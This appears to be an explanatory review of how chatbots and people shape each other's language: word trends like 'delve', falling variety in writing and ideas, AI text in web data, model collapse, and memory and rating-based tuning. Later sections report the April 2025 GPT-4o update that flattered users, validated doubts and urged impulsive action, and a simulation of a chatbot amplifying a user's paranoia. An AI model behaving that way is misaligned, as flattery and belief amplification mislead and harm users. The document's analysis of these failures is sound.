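Public awareness of "delve" as a sign of AI writing fits the start of the decline better. It could also explain why the two largest falls in the podcast results are in sports and in all categories together, where the word had hardly risen, since people can avoid a word they never picked up. But the synthetic control may also have become less accurate, because by 2026 it was extending a match from 2022 by more than three years.

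People can avoid a word for being typical of ChatGPT only if they know that it is. "Showcasing" declined in arXiv abstracts, and the researchers who write them may well have read the papers that identified the word as typical of ChatGPT. Use of "showcase" remained elevated in podcasts, where most speakers had probably heard jokes about "delve" but nothing about the other words.

The third explanation is fashion. Anderson and colleagues compare the rise of these words to the rise of "touch base" and "awesome", which spread in the mid-2000s without AI. Fashion alone doesn't explain why so many of the words ChatGPT favours began to rise faster when it was released, but it may explain some of what happened later, since a word can become tiresome because everyone is using it.

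Most likely, publicity started the decline and newer models then stopped using the word. Words whose use has stayed high are better evidence that people keep what they pick up. Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 no longer overuses most of ChatGPT's signature words. If speakers simply followed the current model, use of "meticulous" should have started falling back to its expected level in late 2025. It hasn't, which could mean that people have kept the word. But they could also still be getting it from other companies' chatbots, older AI-written text or one another, and eight months is a short time to judge from.

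### Whether one rise and fall is an oscillation

People adopted "delve", then reacted against it and may have overcorrected. This single rise and fall can't show that the system oscillates, because ChatGPT's release was one large push from outside. A stable system also moves away and comes back after such a push, and it can overshoot once or twice before it settles.

In an oscillating system, the fall in "delve" would cause the next rise, because a model trained on writing that avoids the word would underuse it until writers took it up again. GPT-5's slight underuse of "delve" could be an early step in this cycle. It could equally be a deliberate correction by OpenAI, in which case the company responded to the same publicity as everyone else and the training text didn't cause the change. So far there is no sign of a second rise.

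The other words don't suggest a general oscillation either. In Bekkerman and colleagues' papers, only 71 of the 867 words that rose after 2022 (about 8 per cent) have dropped back. Those 71 can't be counted as separate cycles, because the same publicity and new models could have brought many of them down together. The remaining 796 may fall later, but most are ordinary words like "establish", which people have little reason to avoid because nobody would recognise them as a chatbot's.

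## Does variety in writing and ideas fall across the population?

Variety falls only if texts become more alike, which can happen even while each text gets better. "Crucial" became much more common in research abstracts after 2022, but that doesn't show that abstracts became less varied. If every author had used the word once more per paper, the average would have risen and authors would still differ as much as before.

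Suppose four people each write a story about the sea, first alone and then with an idea from a chatbot. Readers rate the stories out of ten.

| Writer | Plot alone | Rating | Plot with the chatbot's idea | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Shipwreck | 4 | Treasure map | 6 |
| 2 | Fishing family | 5 | Treasure map | 6 |
| 3 | Mermaid | 5 | Treasure map | 7 |
| 4 | Smuggler | 6 | Stowaway | 7 |

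Every story improves, and the average rating rises from 5 to 6.5. But the stories now have two plots instead of four, and three of the six pairs share a plot, which the writers can't see from their own stories.

### How researchers measure variety

The simplest measure of vocabulary is the type-token ratio, the number of different words in a text divided by its total number of words. "The cat saw the dog" has four different words out of five, so its ratio is 0.8. The ratio measures variety within one text. To tell whether a population's writing is becoming more alike, researchers have to compare texts, for example by calculating how much the ratio varies between them. If every text had a ratio of 0.7, each might have a varied vocabulary, but the variance between texts would be zero.

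To measure variety in ideas, researchers usually use a program to convert each text into a long list of numbers, called an embedding, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. They then score how similar each pair of lists is. Two texts with the same meaning score close to 1, and unrelated texts score much lower.

Whether AI appears to reduce or increase variety can depend on whether we compare stories with each other or count the genres within each one. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration* (2024), participants wrote a story alone on the first day and another with AI on the second, under one of three randomly assigned designs. The average similarity between stories was 0.647 without AI and 0.779 in the design that gave AI the largest role. Yet the average number of genres in each story rose from 3.45 to 4.07. Each story mixed more genres, but the AI led different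 writers towards similar mixtures.

*Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI* (2026) cautions that similarity scores for story outlines are not directly comparable with those for finished stories, so it is hard to say how much variety disappears during writing.

### Writing style after ChatGPT

*The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity* (Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues, 2025), from Morteza Dehghani's group at the University of Southern California, is the largest study of style. The group examined 80,238 arXiv abstracts on computational linguistics and computer vision, 379,583 local news articles from Patch.com, and 318,490 short stories from a Reddit writing forum. The texts date from 2018 to November 2024, except for the news articles, which end a year earlier. For each month, the group measured the variance among texts in four features of vocabulary and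 one of sentence structure, then averaged the five variances.

| Texts | Variance before ChatGPT | At its release | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv abstracts | Falling | No clear change | Fell almost three times as fast |
| Local news | Rising slightly | Large drop | Fell, but only just significantly |
| Reddit stories | No clear trend | No clear change | Fell |

Axios' *AI is changing how we write and speak* (2026) reports that diversity of style "dropped sharply" after ChatGPT's release. Only the local news shows a sudden drop, and ChatGPT is unlikely to have caused it, because thousands of local contributors would have had to adopt ChatGPT within weeks. ChatGPT is a more plausible cause of the slower declines in abstracts and stories. The average of the five features rose over the same period, so style both shifted and became more uniform.

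Sourati and colleagues also tested whether the share of texts that a detector classified as AI-written helped predict later changes in variance. It did for abstracts and Reddit stories, but not for news. The Reddit result is fragile because the model is flexible enough to fit accidental patterns. It uses a delay of up to 20 months, and the reported statistics imply that it estimates 41 numbers from 62 months of data.

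Their rewriting experiment is better evidence of cause. They took 1,000 abstracts and 1,000 Reddit stories from before ChatGPT and asked GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and Gemini Pro to rephrase them or correct their grammar. The variance of a combined complexity score fell by 16 to about 50 per cent in 11 of the 12 combinations of model, instruction and source. (The summary in Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) gives the range as 21 to 50 per cent.) In the other combination, Llama 3 correcting the grammar of abstracts, variance rose by 23 per cent. Most of the rewritten texts kept almost the same meaning, so a measure of ideas would not have detected the change.

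The rewriting also removed clues about who had written a text. In other writing samples, programs that predict authors' age, politics or personality became about 6 percentage points less accurate after the models rewrote the text. The programs' errors skewed toward classifying authors as older, male and Democratic.

None of this shows that people have changed how they write unaided. Dehghani told Axios that even people who don't use chatbots are starting to write like them. His claim would fit the podcast evidence on individual words, but the study relies on published texts and so can't test it.

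### What people ask chatbots about

Writing could become more uniform even if people still think about the same range of things. To test whether that range is narrowing, Qiu and colleagues analysed WildChat, a dataset of about 838,000 conversations that 167,062 people had with GPT models over a year through a third-party website. They used a language model to extract 5.4 million concepts and sorted these into a tree that groups specific concepts into increasingly broad clusters. Most of their tests cover the 2.5 per cent of concepts most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

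Their main measure, lineage diversity, depends on the smallest cluster that contains both of two randomly chosen concepts:

lineage diversity = 1 − log(average of tree size ÷ size of shared cluster) ÷ log(tree size)

On this score, a small group of users who keep raising the same subject could look like a general loss of variety. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, two unrelated concepts share no cluster smaller than the whole tree, so their ratio is 1. If every pair is like this, the score is 1. If every pair shares a cluster of 100 concepts, the ratio is 100 and the score is 0.5. But the score is also about 0.5 if 99 pairs in 100 are unrelated and the last pair is identical, because that pair has a ratio of 10,000. Qiu and colleagues reduced this problem by removing about 98,000 conversations with near-identical openings, most of which came from people using the site to run their own software.

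Qiu and colleagues found that, over the year, diversity on moral, political and religious subjects fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5-turbo. Across all subjects, it fell for both models. They suggest that diversity may sometimes rise because users discover more things to do with a chatbot. The rise for GPT-3.5-turbo also depends on the measure used. Lineage diversity rose on moral, political and religious subjects, but an alternative measure based on how deep concepts lie in the tree fell.

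They then tested whether the trend turned downwards when the website switched to a new GPT version. Most other influences, such as people's changing interests, should act gradually and not cause a sudden turn on those dates. The trend in lineage diversity turned downwards at all three switches with enough data, one for GPT-4 and two for GPT-3.5-turbo. For the last GPT-3.5-turbo version, the result depended on the measure.

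A changing mix of users could produce the same pattern. GPT-4 conversations are missing for about four months, and people with specialised tasks may have moved from one model to the other. Qiu and colleagues therefore compared messages from each of the most active 1 per cent of users before and after version changes, adjusting for time, language and other factors. All six estimates were in the direction of lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant, and the estimate for the main measure was not (p = 0.07).

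The bends are suggestive evidence that new versions change what people ask about, but that is only half of the feedback loop. If a new version refused different requests or gave longer answers, users would respond at once, whatever its developer had trained it on. To show the whole loop, the researchers would need evidence that training on users' earlier messages had made the new version narrower. They say they don't know why the drops occurred, and suggest randomised experiments, for example with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

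### Experiments on ideas

Randomised experiments have shown that AI can make people's ideas more alike. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity* (2024), Doshi and Hauser gave some writers access to story ideas from GPT-4. Readers judged these writers' stories to be more creative, better written and more enjoyable, especially when the writer was less creative to begin with. The stories were also more similar to one another than those written without AI. Doshi and Hauser compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer gains by using AI while the range of new stories shrinks. *Epitome* (2025) repeated the experiment in Chinese and found that AI-assisted stories were 9 to 11 per cent more similar than unassisted ones.

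A larger experiment found the opposite. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2024) asked 844 volunteers for unusual uses of a tyre, a shoe, a table, a bottle or a pair of trousers. Before answering, participants ranked a set of examples. In the control condition, these were the six most recent answers from participants in that condition. In the other conditions, ideas from GPT-3.5 replaced a few or many of these answers, with or without a label. Each new answer became an example for later participants, and the chain restarted after every 20 answers.

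Participants who saw many AI ideas produced a more varied set of answers. The effect size was about 0.3, on a scale where 0 means no difference and 1 means every value is higher with AI. Seeing a few AI ideas had a smaller effect, and only when the ideas were unlabelled. An automatic scorer found no difference in how original the individual answers were.

| | Doshi and Hauser | Ashkinaze and colleagues |
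|---|---|---|
| Task | Write a short story | Suggest one use for an object |
| AI's role | Gives the writer story ideas | Supplies some of the examples |
| Comparison group | Writers without AI ideas | People who saw earlier participants' ideas |
| Individual work | More creative | No more creative |
| Variety of the set | Lower | Higher |

### Why the experiments disagree

The comparison groups seem to explain the different results better than the measure does, because both experiments compared the meanings of texts with similar methods. Doshi and Hauser's unassisted writers worked independently, so the experiment gave them no common influence, while the AI gave one to the assisted writers. Ashkinaze and colleagues' control group had a common influence even without AI, because its members kept seeing each other's ideas. Their answers became more alike by about 0.4 points per step on a 100-point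 scale, or roughly 7 points over a full chain. With many AI ideas, the trend was slightly towards more variety.

The AI ideas came from outside the chain, so they interrupted people's copying of one another. New ideas from strangers might have worked just as well, but the experiment didn't test this. Whether AI reduces variety therefore depends on what it replaces. It can reduce variety among people who would otherwise think independently, but increase it in a group whose members mostly copy each other.

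Ashkinaze and colleagues also suggest that variety may fall only when people actively work with a chatbot, not when they passively see AI ideas. The task could matter as well. Someone listing uses for a tyre can easily think of another, while a writer who accepts a plot has to build the whole story around it. No experiment has varied the task, the type of exposure and the comparison group together, so their separate effects remain unknown. *Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (2026) similarly criticises existing studies for covering only a few fixed combinations of tasks, models and users.

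The stage at which people use AI seems to determine which kind of variety they lose. *One Tool, One Taste?* (2026) cites a synthesis of earlier work, which concluded that the loss of variety depends on where AI is used in the creative process. In *Designing human and generative AI collaboration*, similarity was 0.710 when people kept most of the creative work and 0.779 when AI led the search for ideas. Sourati and colleagues used models on finished writing, which made the style more uniform but left the meaning almost unchanged. *Individual Gain, Collective Loss* (2026) describes three studies by Moon, Green and Kushlev in which an essay by a person added two to eight times as much to the variety of the set as an essay written entirely by GPT-4.

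The main meta-analysis agrees with Doshi and Hauser, but its evidence is limited. In *Generative AI and Creativity*, Holzner, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025) found that AI assistance reduced the diversity of ideas by 0.86 standard deviations on average. That figure comes from six experiments in four studies, with 1,017 participants in total, and does not include the diversity result from Ashkinaze and colleagues' 844 participants. One of the four studies also appears to compare people's stories with stories by 60 models, rather than stories people wrote with and without AI.

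Leaving out any single experiment doesn't remove the effect. But the results differ so much that, on the reported figures, the true effect in a new experiment could plausibly lie anywhere from −2.5 to +0.8 standard deviations. The average is therefore a poor guide to what would happen in any one situation. Holzner and colleagues say it is unclear whether the finding extends beyond GPT-4 and text-based tasks, and newer models may well behave differently.

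Some of the narrowing may also be preventable. *Diverse AI Personas Can Mitigate the Homogenization Effect in Human-AI Collaborative Ideation* (2025) reports that stories were less alike when writers received ideas from different AI personas, though the study had limited statistical power. If the finding is correct, much of the loss of variety comes from giving everyone the same source of ideas.

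### Whether sameness limits itself

In some activities, people have good reason to converge. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study by Riedl and Bogert of 52,000 chess players who used AI analysis. Their play improved, but the variety of strategies on the platform fell as they adopted similar openings. Some of that lost variety may have been bad moves, and a player whose new opening fails will lose games and can drop it.

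Writers compete for attention, and a story is worth less if readers have seen ten like it. This could push writers back toward variety. In *Modeling the Coevolution of Human Skills and AI Adoption*, Frigerio, Caruso and colleagues (2026) assume that AI-assisted work loses value as more people use AI. In their illustration, its value falls from 0.60 when almost nobody uses AI to 0.35 when everyone does. People who notice this should start working without AI again, which would restore some variety. One-off experiments like Doshi and Hauser's can't capture this response, because their writers can't change their approach after seeing how similar the stories are.

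In the model, people who rely on AI also gradually lose the skill to work without it, which reinforces their reliance. If that loss outweighs the penalty for being unoriginal, the population can get stuck at a high level of AI use even though everyone's work looks alike. Frigerio and colleagues find that more varied AI output can make widespread use harder to reverse, because it weakens the penalty that would have driven people away.

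## Does what people absorb from models return to the models?

A narrower range of stories, or a new taste for "meticulous", affects future AI models only if it gets into their training data. People can put it there by posting text that a chatbot wrote, which has all the model's habits, or by writing or speaking for themselves after picking up some of those habits. Studies of the web measure how much text chatbots have written. They can't measure how much people's own writing has changed, because a detector that works properly will classify text as human if a person wrote it unaided, even if that person learned to say "meticulous" from a chatbot.

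### How much of the web chatbots have written

The Pew Research Center, a US research organisation, estimated in August 2026 that 10 per cent of English-language webpages in July 2026 showed significant signs of AI writing or editing (Bestvater, Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How Much of the Internet Is Written With AI?*). The researchers took 10,000 random pages from each of 49 snapshots made since January 2021 by Common Crawl, a non-profit that archives the public web. They used a program called Open Pangram to score each text from 0 (human) to 1 (AI), and counted every page that scored at least 0.2 as showing these signs.

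Pew Research Center also checked the detector. It still flagged about 1 per cent of pages from before ChatGPT. It agreed with the same developer's commercial detector on 96 per cent of a sample of 62,370 pages, but people wrote most of those pages, and two detectors will often agree on such pages by chance. Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement, was 0.61 on a scale where 1 is perfect.

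Much of the web is older than ChatGPT. Among pages dated after its release, 35 per cent showed signs of AI writing, but only 10 to 15 per cent of pages carry a date, and those pages may not be typical. In *The Impact of AI-Generated Text on the Internet*, Dolezal, Alam and colleagues (2026) also found a figure of about 35 per cent for websites newly published by mid-2025.

Visokay, Pan and colleagues put the overall share much higher in *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026). They estimate that 24 per cent of all pages in August 2026, and 33 per cent of English-only pages, contained text that AI had written or edited. They ran Open Pangram on 5.1 million pages and a second detector on the English ones, then corrected for human text the detectors wrongly flagged and AI text they missed. They criticise Pew for reporting only what one detector flagged.

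That criticism explains little of the gap. Open Pangram caught about 72 per cent of fully AI-written English texts in one benchmark. If it did as well in Pew's sample and wrongly flagged 1 per cent of human pages, a flagged share of 10 per cent would imply a true share of about 13 per cent. The choice of pages probably matters more. Visokay and colleagues extracted each page's main text and excluded pages that they couldn't read or that had fewer than 500 characters of main text, which removed 42 per cent of the archive. Pew used all the text in the body of each page. Open Pangram also flagged 4.5 per cent of English-only pages from before 2022 in the Visokay study, compared with 1 per cent in Pew's, so the two teams can't have used it in the same way. A flaw in Open Pangram could distort both estimates.

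AI text is least common on the sites that other sites link to most. Visokay and colleagues found it on 11.6 per cent of pages in the most central group, which includes Wikimedia and the Internet Archive, and on 27.5 per cent in the least central. They found it on about 6 per cent of pages on .edu and .gov sites. A developer who favours established sources would therefore collect less AI text than the average suggests. But the overall share has risen by about 8 percentage points a year since January 2025, compared with less than 5 points a year before that.

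### From webpages to training data

Developers filter web archives before training on them. *The FineWeb Datasets* (2024) documents a public training set made from Common Crawl. Its makers extracted the text, kept pages that appeared to be in English, and removed repetitive, low-quality and nearly duplicate pages.

Some junk survives this process. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (2026) searched FineWeb for pages from Nepenthes, a program that traps web crawlers in a maze of computer-generated nonsense. Two Common Crawl snapshots had captured 36 such pages. One of them was in FineWeb, where the language filter had scored it as English with 98.5 per cent confidence. Fluent chatbot text should get through much more easily. *FineWeb*, Hugging Face's account of the dataset, reports that words typical of ChatGPT rose steeply in recent crawls. Models trained on those crawls performed well, though Hugging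 Face says its simple test can't show that AI text was the reason.

Tracing web text into commercial models is much harder. OpenAI and Anthropic run their own crawls. Even for Llama 3 and Mixtral, which anyone can download, the developers have not released the training data, and Hugging Face says that outsiders know very little about how the developers created it. Nobody outside the companies can therefore use the share of webpages that contain a kind of text to calculate that text's share of the training data.

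A chatbot can also take in AI text without retraining, by looking up webpages before it answers. *RAG Collapse* (2026) collected the pages that ChatGPT cited in reply to a set of questions and classified 38.9 per cent of them as AI-generated in January 2026 and 42.7 per cent in June. Text can return this way as soon as a search finds it, but it has no further effect once the chatbot stops retrieving the page.

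### Conversations, ratings and OpenAI's goblins

Companies also collect training material from their own products. Several train on conversations with users who haven't opted out, and OpenAI has used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, according to a statement quoted by Willison (2025). Training on a conversation could pass on both the user's wording and the model's, while a rating passes on only a preference between answers. The companies don't publish how much conversations or ratings contribute to a particular model.

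OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case in which a model's own habit, mentioning goblins, returned through training. After GPT-5.1 came out, ChatGPT used the word "goblin" 175 per cent more often. An optional "Nerdy" personality produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but two thirds of its mentions of goblins, about 80 times as many per response as in the rest.

OpenAI had trained the Nerdy personality with a reward for playful style. In 76 per cent of the datasets it checked, the reward scored answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" above answers to the same problem without them. The words then also became more common without the Nerdy instruction, by nearly the same proportion as with it. OpenAI also reused its models' answers as examples for later training, and found that many of the examples for GPT-5.5 mentioned goblins. It retired the personality in March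 2026, removed the reward and filtered the data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training and used the words more than its predecessor had.

This loop could run entirely inside OpenAI, because the word "goblin" could pass from one model to the next without anyone else starting to use it. Users mainly contributed complaints. OpenAI doesn't say whether any of the examples came from users' conversations. It also doesn't separate the effect of the reward from the effect of reusing the model's answers, so we can't tell from its account how strongly the reused text itself passed the habit on.

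### How model collapse works

The goblins spread because training favoured them. In model collapse, variety can disappear even if nothing in training favours one word over another. A developer trains a model on human text, then trains the next model on text the first one generated, and so on. Each new model learns from a limited sample of what the previous one could have written. Suppose a phrase appears in one text out of 200. A sample of 100 texts has a 61 per cent chance of missing it, and if a model learns only from a sample without the phrase, the phrase can't reach later models through that model's output.

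*Context Collapse* (2026) lists two further causes. A model may be too simple for its data, as when someone fits a single bell curve to two separate clusters, or the training method may introduce its own bias. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes how all three kinds of error accumulate over generations.

The loss from sampling can be calculated exactly for a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve. Start with a variance of 1, draw 100 samples, fit a new normal distribution to them, draw 100 samples from that, and so on. The fitted variance is the samples' average squared distance from their own mean. Samples lie slightly closer to their own mean than to the true one, so on average each fit has 99/100 of the previous variance:

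expected variance after 100 generations = 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37

A typical run ends below the average, at about 0.13, because a few runs with high variance pull the average up. Statisticians often divide by 99 instead of 100 to correct the bias in each fit. That keeps the average at 1, but a typical run still falls to about 0.36.

With 10,000 samples in each generation, the expected loss over 100 generations is 1 per cent. Developers train models on far more text than that, so the models are unlikely to lose common patterns this way. They could still lose a rare dialect or an unusual opinion that appears in only a few hundred documents.

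### Whether keeping human data prevents it

Shumailov and colleagues made the problem widely known with a 2024 *Nature* paper. They trained a small language model on Wikipedia text, then trained each new model on the previous model's output, and the text got worse with each generation. It degraded much less when they kept a tenth of the original data in every round.

Other researchers soon replied that new AI text adds to the existing human text and doesn't replace it. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a proof that in linear regression, a simple statistical model, the error stays bounded if each generation trains on the original data plus everything generated since. The error also stays bounded for the bell curve. The table shows the curve's expected variance, as a percentage of the original, for different kinds of training data.

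| Training data in each generation | After 100 generations | After 1,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 samples from the latest model | 37% | Almost 0% |
| 1 new human sample, 99 from the latest model | 68% | 66% |
| 10 new human samples, 90 from the latest model | 95% | 95% |
| The original 100 human samples and 100 from every model so far | 98% | 98% |

*The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) likewise argues that even 1 per cent of real data changes the outcome qualitatively. The damage can still be considerable, since with one human sample in 100 the centre of the curve typically ends up about 0.6 of the original standard deviation from where it began.

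*A Closer Look at Model Collapse* also cites work by Dohmatob and colleagues, who argue that accumulating data only delays collapse and that mixing real and synthetic data does not prevent it. According to *Context Collapse*, the same researchers showed that as little as 0.1 per cent synthetic data can stop a model from improving.

This disagreement is partly about what counts as collapse. Suppose the true average of some quantity is 0, but one data point in 1,000 is synthetic and the synthetic points average 10. As more data is added in the same mixture, the estimated average approaches 0.01 instead of 0. The estimate stops improving, as the theorem predicts, but the remaining error may be too small to matter.

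Many developers now add synthetic text deliberately. DatologyAI, which sells data curation and so has a commercial interest in the result, reports in *BeyondWeb* (2025) that its generated text makes models perform much better than traditional web datasets do. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) studies how to rewrite webpages into structured formats such as tutorials. In the worst case, only 0.057 per cent of 10.5 million documents overlapped with the tests, so leaked test questions are unlikely to explain any improvement in scores. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) reports that ordinary Common Crawl text resembled the test texts more closely than other training data did, yet didn't produce high-performing models. Text can therefore be useful for training without being the closest match to what people write.

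All of this is consistent with the theory of collapse. A model that rewrites a human webpage starts from information a person supplied, and a curator can discard bad results. That is very different from 100 generations of models learning only from each other. Better test scores also don't show that a model has kept rare phrases and opinions.

The AI text that people post online isn't curated this way. Dolezal and colleagues found that AI-written pages were 33 per cent more similar to one another in meaning than other pages. They also say it is unclear whether models still collapse when the text comes from many different models instead of successive generations of one model. If those models make different mistakes, some of the mistakes might cancel out.

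### Whether altered human language has changed a later model

No published study seems to have shown that a model changed because people had absorbed an earlier model's language. Wu and colleagues include this effect in their equations for epistemic collapse, but they assume its strength. They predict that variety will fall in human writing and in training data, and leave these predictions for others to test.

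GPT-5's weaker preference for "delve" doesn't show that what people absorb from models returns to the models. Yakura and colleagues write that OpenAI reacted to the word's notoriety, but their evidence is the newer models' lower use of the word, which is what they are trying to explain. A model that simply copied recent webpages would probably have used "delve" more, since Pew found that words of this kind more than doubled in frequency between 2023 and 2026.

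Changes in the later stages of training are a more likely cause. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) compares base models, which have learned only from large text collections, with versions that developers then trained as assistants. When given the same openings from human texts, the assistant versions continued them in a less human style than the base models did. Dolezal and colleagues expect AI text on the web to have little effect on these later stages, because those stages mostly use newly produced data. OpenAI could therefore have removed "delve" by changing its examples or rewards, regardless of what people were writing online.

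The podcast evidence suggests that people's own speech carries little of what they absorb from models back to the models, at least for words. ChatGPT's revisions multiplied the odds of "delve" by more than 50, while the word's use in science and technology podcasts rose by a factor of 1.44. On a logarithmic scale, the rise in speech was less than a tenth of the model's preference (0.36 compared with 3.9). Even if a later model copied those speakers perfectly, the gain from one pass through the loop would be below 0.1, and the preference would soon fade unless something else sustained it.

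This calculation is rough because many of the speakers may rarely have used ChatGPT, and people may pick up other habits more easily. Participants in Glickman and Sharot's faces experiment absorbed about two fifths of the network's bias. Text that someone copies straight from a chatbot keeps all of the model's habits, so copying is the stronger route back to the models.

The size of the change also matters for Yakura and colleagues' claim that human language is no longer an independent anchor. Suppose people settle a tenth of the way from their original habits towards the model's. In the bell-curve example, ten samples from these people would then hold the centre in place about as well as nine from people the model had never influenced. The anchor would fail only if people kept moving further from their original habits in each generation.

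### What would close the gap

OpenAI could trace the goblins because it had the model's answers during training, their scores and the examples the model trained on next. For "delve", it would need to release how often the word appeared in the data for each stage of training, the source and date of that text, and whether its rewards or filters penalised the word. It could also test a copy of GPT-5 saved before the later stages. If that copy already avoided "delve", changes to the rewards in those stages couldn't be the whole explanation.

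Outside researchers could test the return path on a smaller scale. The podcasts that Yakura and colleagues studied contain about 6.6 billion words, assuming 9,000 words an hour, and most of the speech appears to be unscripted. Researchers could train one small model on the recent transcripts and another on an edited copy. In the copy, they would replace enough uses of the words ChatGPT favours with synonyms to bring those words down to the frequency the synthetic controls predict. Any consistent difference between the models' vocabularies would come from the change in human speech.

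They would have to repeat the comparison after giving both models the same assistant training. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) found that text planted on the web can shift a base model, but that assistant training removes more of the effect in larger models.

An easier test would extend the faces experiment. Glickman and Sharot already have judgements from people who worked with a biased network. They could train a second network on those people's first answers and see whether it is more biased than the original.

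## What saved memory and user ratings do in deployed chatbots

A habit may take a year or more to return to a model through webpages. But a chatbot with saved memory can respond to what a user said yesterday, and a company that trains on users' ratings can change its chatbot for everyone within weeks. In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, that it had trained using users' ratings. It withdrew that version within days because it flattered people.

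### How a chatbot remembers a user

Memory software works in three steps. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that she avoids milk when she has a cold, because she thinks it makes her congestion worse. The software extracts a short note, such as "believes milk worsens colds". When she comes back with a question about her son's cough, it retrieves the notes that seem related. It then adds them to the context, which is all the text the model reads before it answers. Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MemSyco-Bench*, write the process roughly as follows, where G is the model:

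saved notes M = Extract(past conversations)

retrieved notes R = Retrieve(question, M)

answer = G(question, R)

Some large products seem to skip the retrieval step. According to *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), leaked instructions suggest that ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini usually add a fixed set of notes at the start of every conversation. The note about milk would then be there even when the user asked about her taxes.

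Unlike saving notes, tuning changes the model itself. It adjusts the model's weights, the billions of numbers learned in training, to make answers that score well on one or more reward signals more likely.

| | Saved memory | Training on ratings |
|---|---|---|
| What changes | The text the model reads | The model's weights |
| Who gets the change | One user | Everyone on the new version |
| When it takes effect | By the next conversation | Perhaps after weeks |
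| How to undo it | Delete the note | Restore the old version or train again |

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The April update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they may have made the model sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

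One of the changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a hypothetical example, an honest criticism scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. If ratings count for 20 per cent of the total, the criticism scores higher overall, by 7.4 to 6.6. At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.2 to 6.8.

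OpenAI saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

OpenAI's tests before the release generally looked good, but none of the tests it used to approve releases measured sycophancy, and it had not told its expert testers to look for it. Some testers said the model felt slightly off. But a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it measured ratings, preferences between answers and usage, which would tend to favour a model trained to earn good ratings.

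The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o (the ChatGPT version)*, objected to "absurd, unearned praise" and said the model called people brilliant, visionary and sometimes even divine. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that something was wrong. Late that night it reduced much of the effect by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

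Users' ratings had reinforced the model's agreeableness, and complaints and staff judgement then corrected it from outside the training process. People presumably gave both the ratings and the complaints in good faith, but they were judging different things. Users who give a thumbs-up are judging one answer as they read it, while those who complain can draw on several days of use. OpenAI's earlier account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributes the problem to putting too much weight on short-term feedback.

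The episode shows only one cycle of feedback. The ratings that trained the update must have come from people using earlier versions, and OpenAI doesn't describe training a further model on ratings of the flattering one, so we can't tell whether the flattery would have kept growing. The flattery was also unusually blatant. A smaller shift towards agreement might have stayed in use, since even this one had passed the tests.

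### How a belief can grow between one person and a chatbot

*Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) describes a loop, called bidirectional belief amplification, that could harm vulnerable users within a single long conversation. *Folie à deux* is a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

Suppose a man notices that his team went to lunch without him, and asks a chatbot whether they are trying to exclude him. The chatbot's developer trained it on ratings from people who liked to have their feelings validated, so it treats his suspicion as reasonable. He takes the reply as the view of a knowledgeable and sympathetic outsider, and becomes more certain. His next message is more suspicious, and because the model reads the whole conversation before each reply, its next reply is too. If the product has memory, a saved note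 about hostile colleagues can carry the suspicion into later conversations.

He may also come to feel that the chatbot understands him, and as his belief grows, talk less to friends who could have told him that the lunch was unplanned. Dohnány and colleagues expect the risk to be greatest for people with certain psychiatric conditions. People with psychosis tend to form confident beliefs on little evidence. Socially anxious people may prefer a companion that won't reject them, and isolated people may spend more time with chatbots.

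To test the mechanism, the researchers simulated 300 conversations that began with the uninvited lunch. One copy of GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia from 1 to 10. A chatbot message that was one unit more paranoid predicted a user reply that was 0.374 units more paranoid, and the user's effect on the chatbot was 0.450.

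These figures show influence in both directions, but they don't show that paranoia must keep growing. If both figures are in points on the rating scale, a change on one side that influences the other comes back at 0.374 × 0.450, or about 17 per cent, of its original size. Whether paranoia grows also depends on how much of its previous level each side would keep from one turn to the next without the other's influence. On these figures, a rise in paranoia would fade if each side kept half of it, but would grow if each kept two thirds.

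The researchers had also given each chatbot one of six personas, some of which reinforced paranoia, so the simulation doesn't show how an ordinary chatbot behaves. Dohnány and colleagues accept that it provides little evidence about human thinking, because it had no human users.

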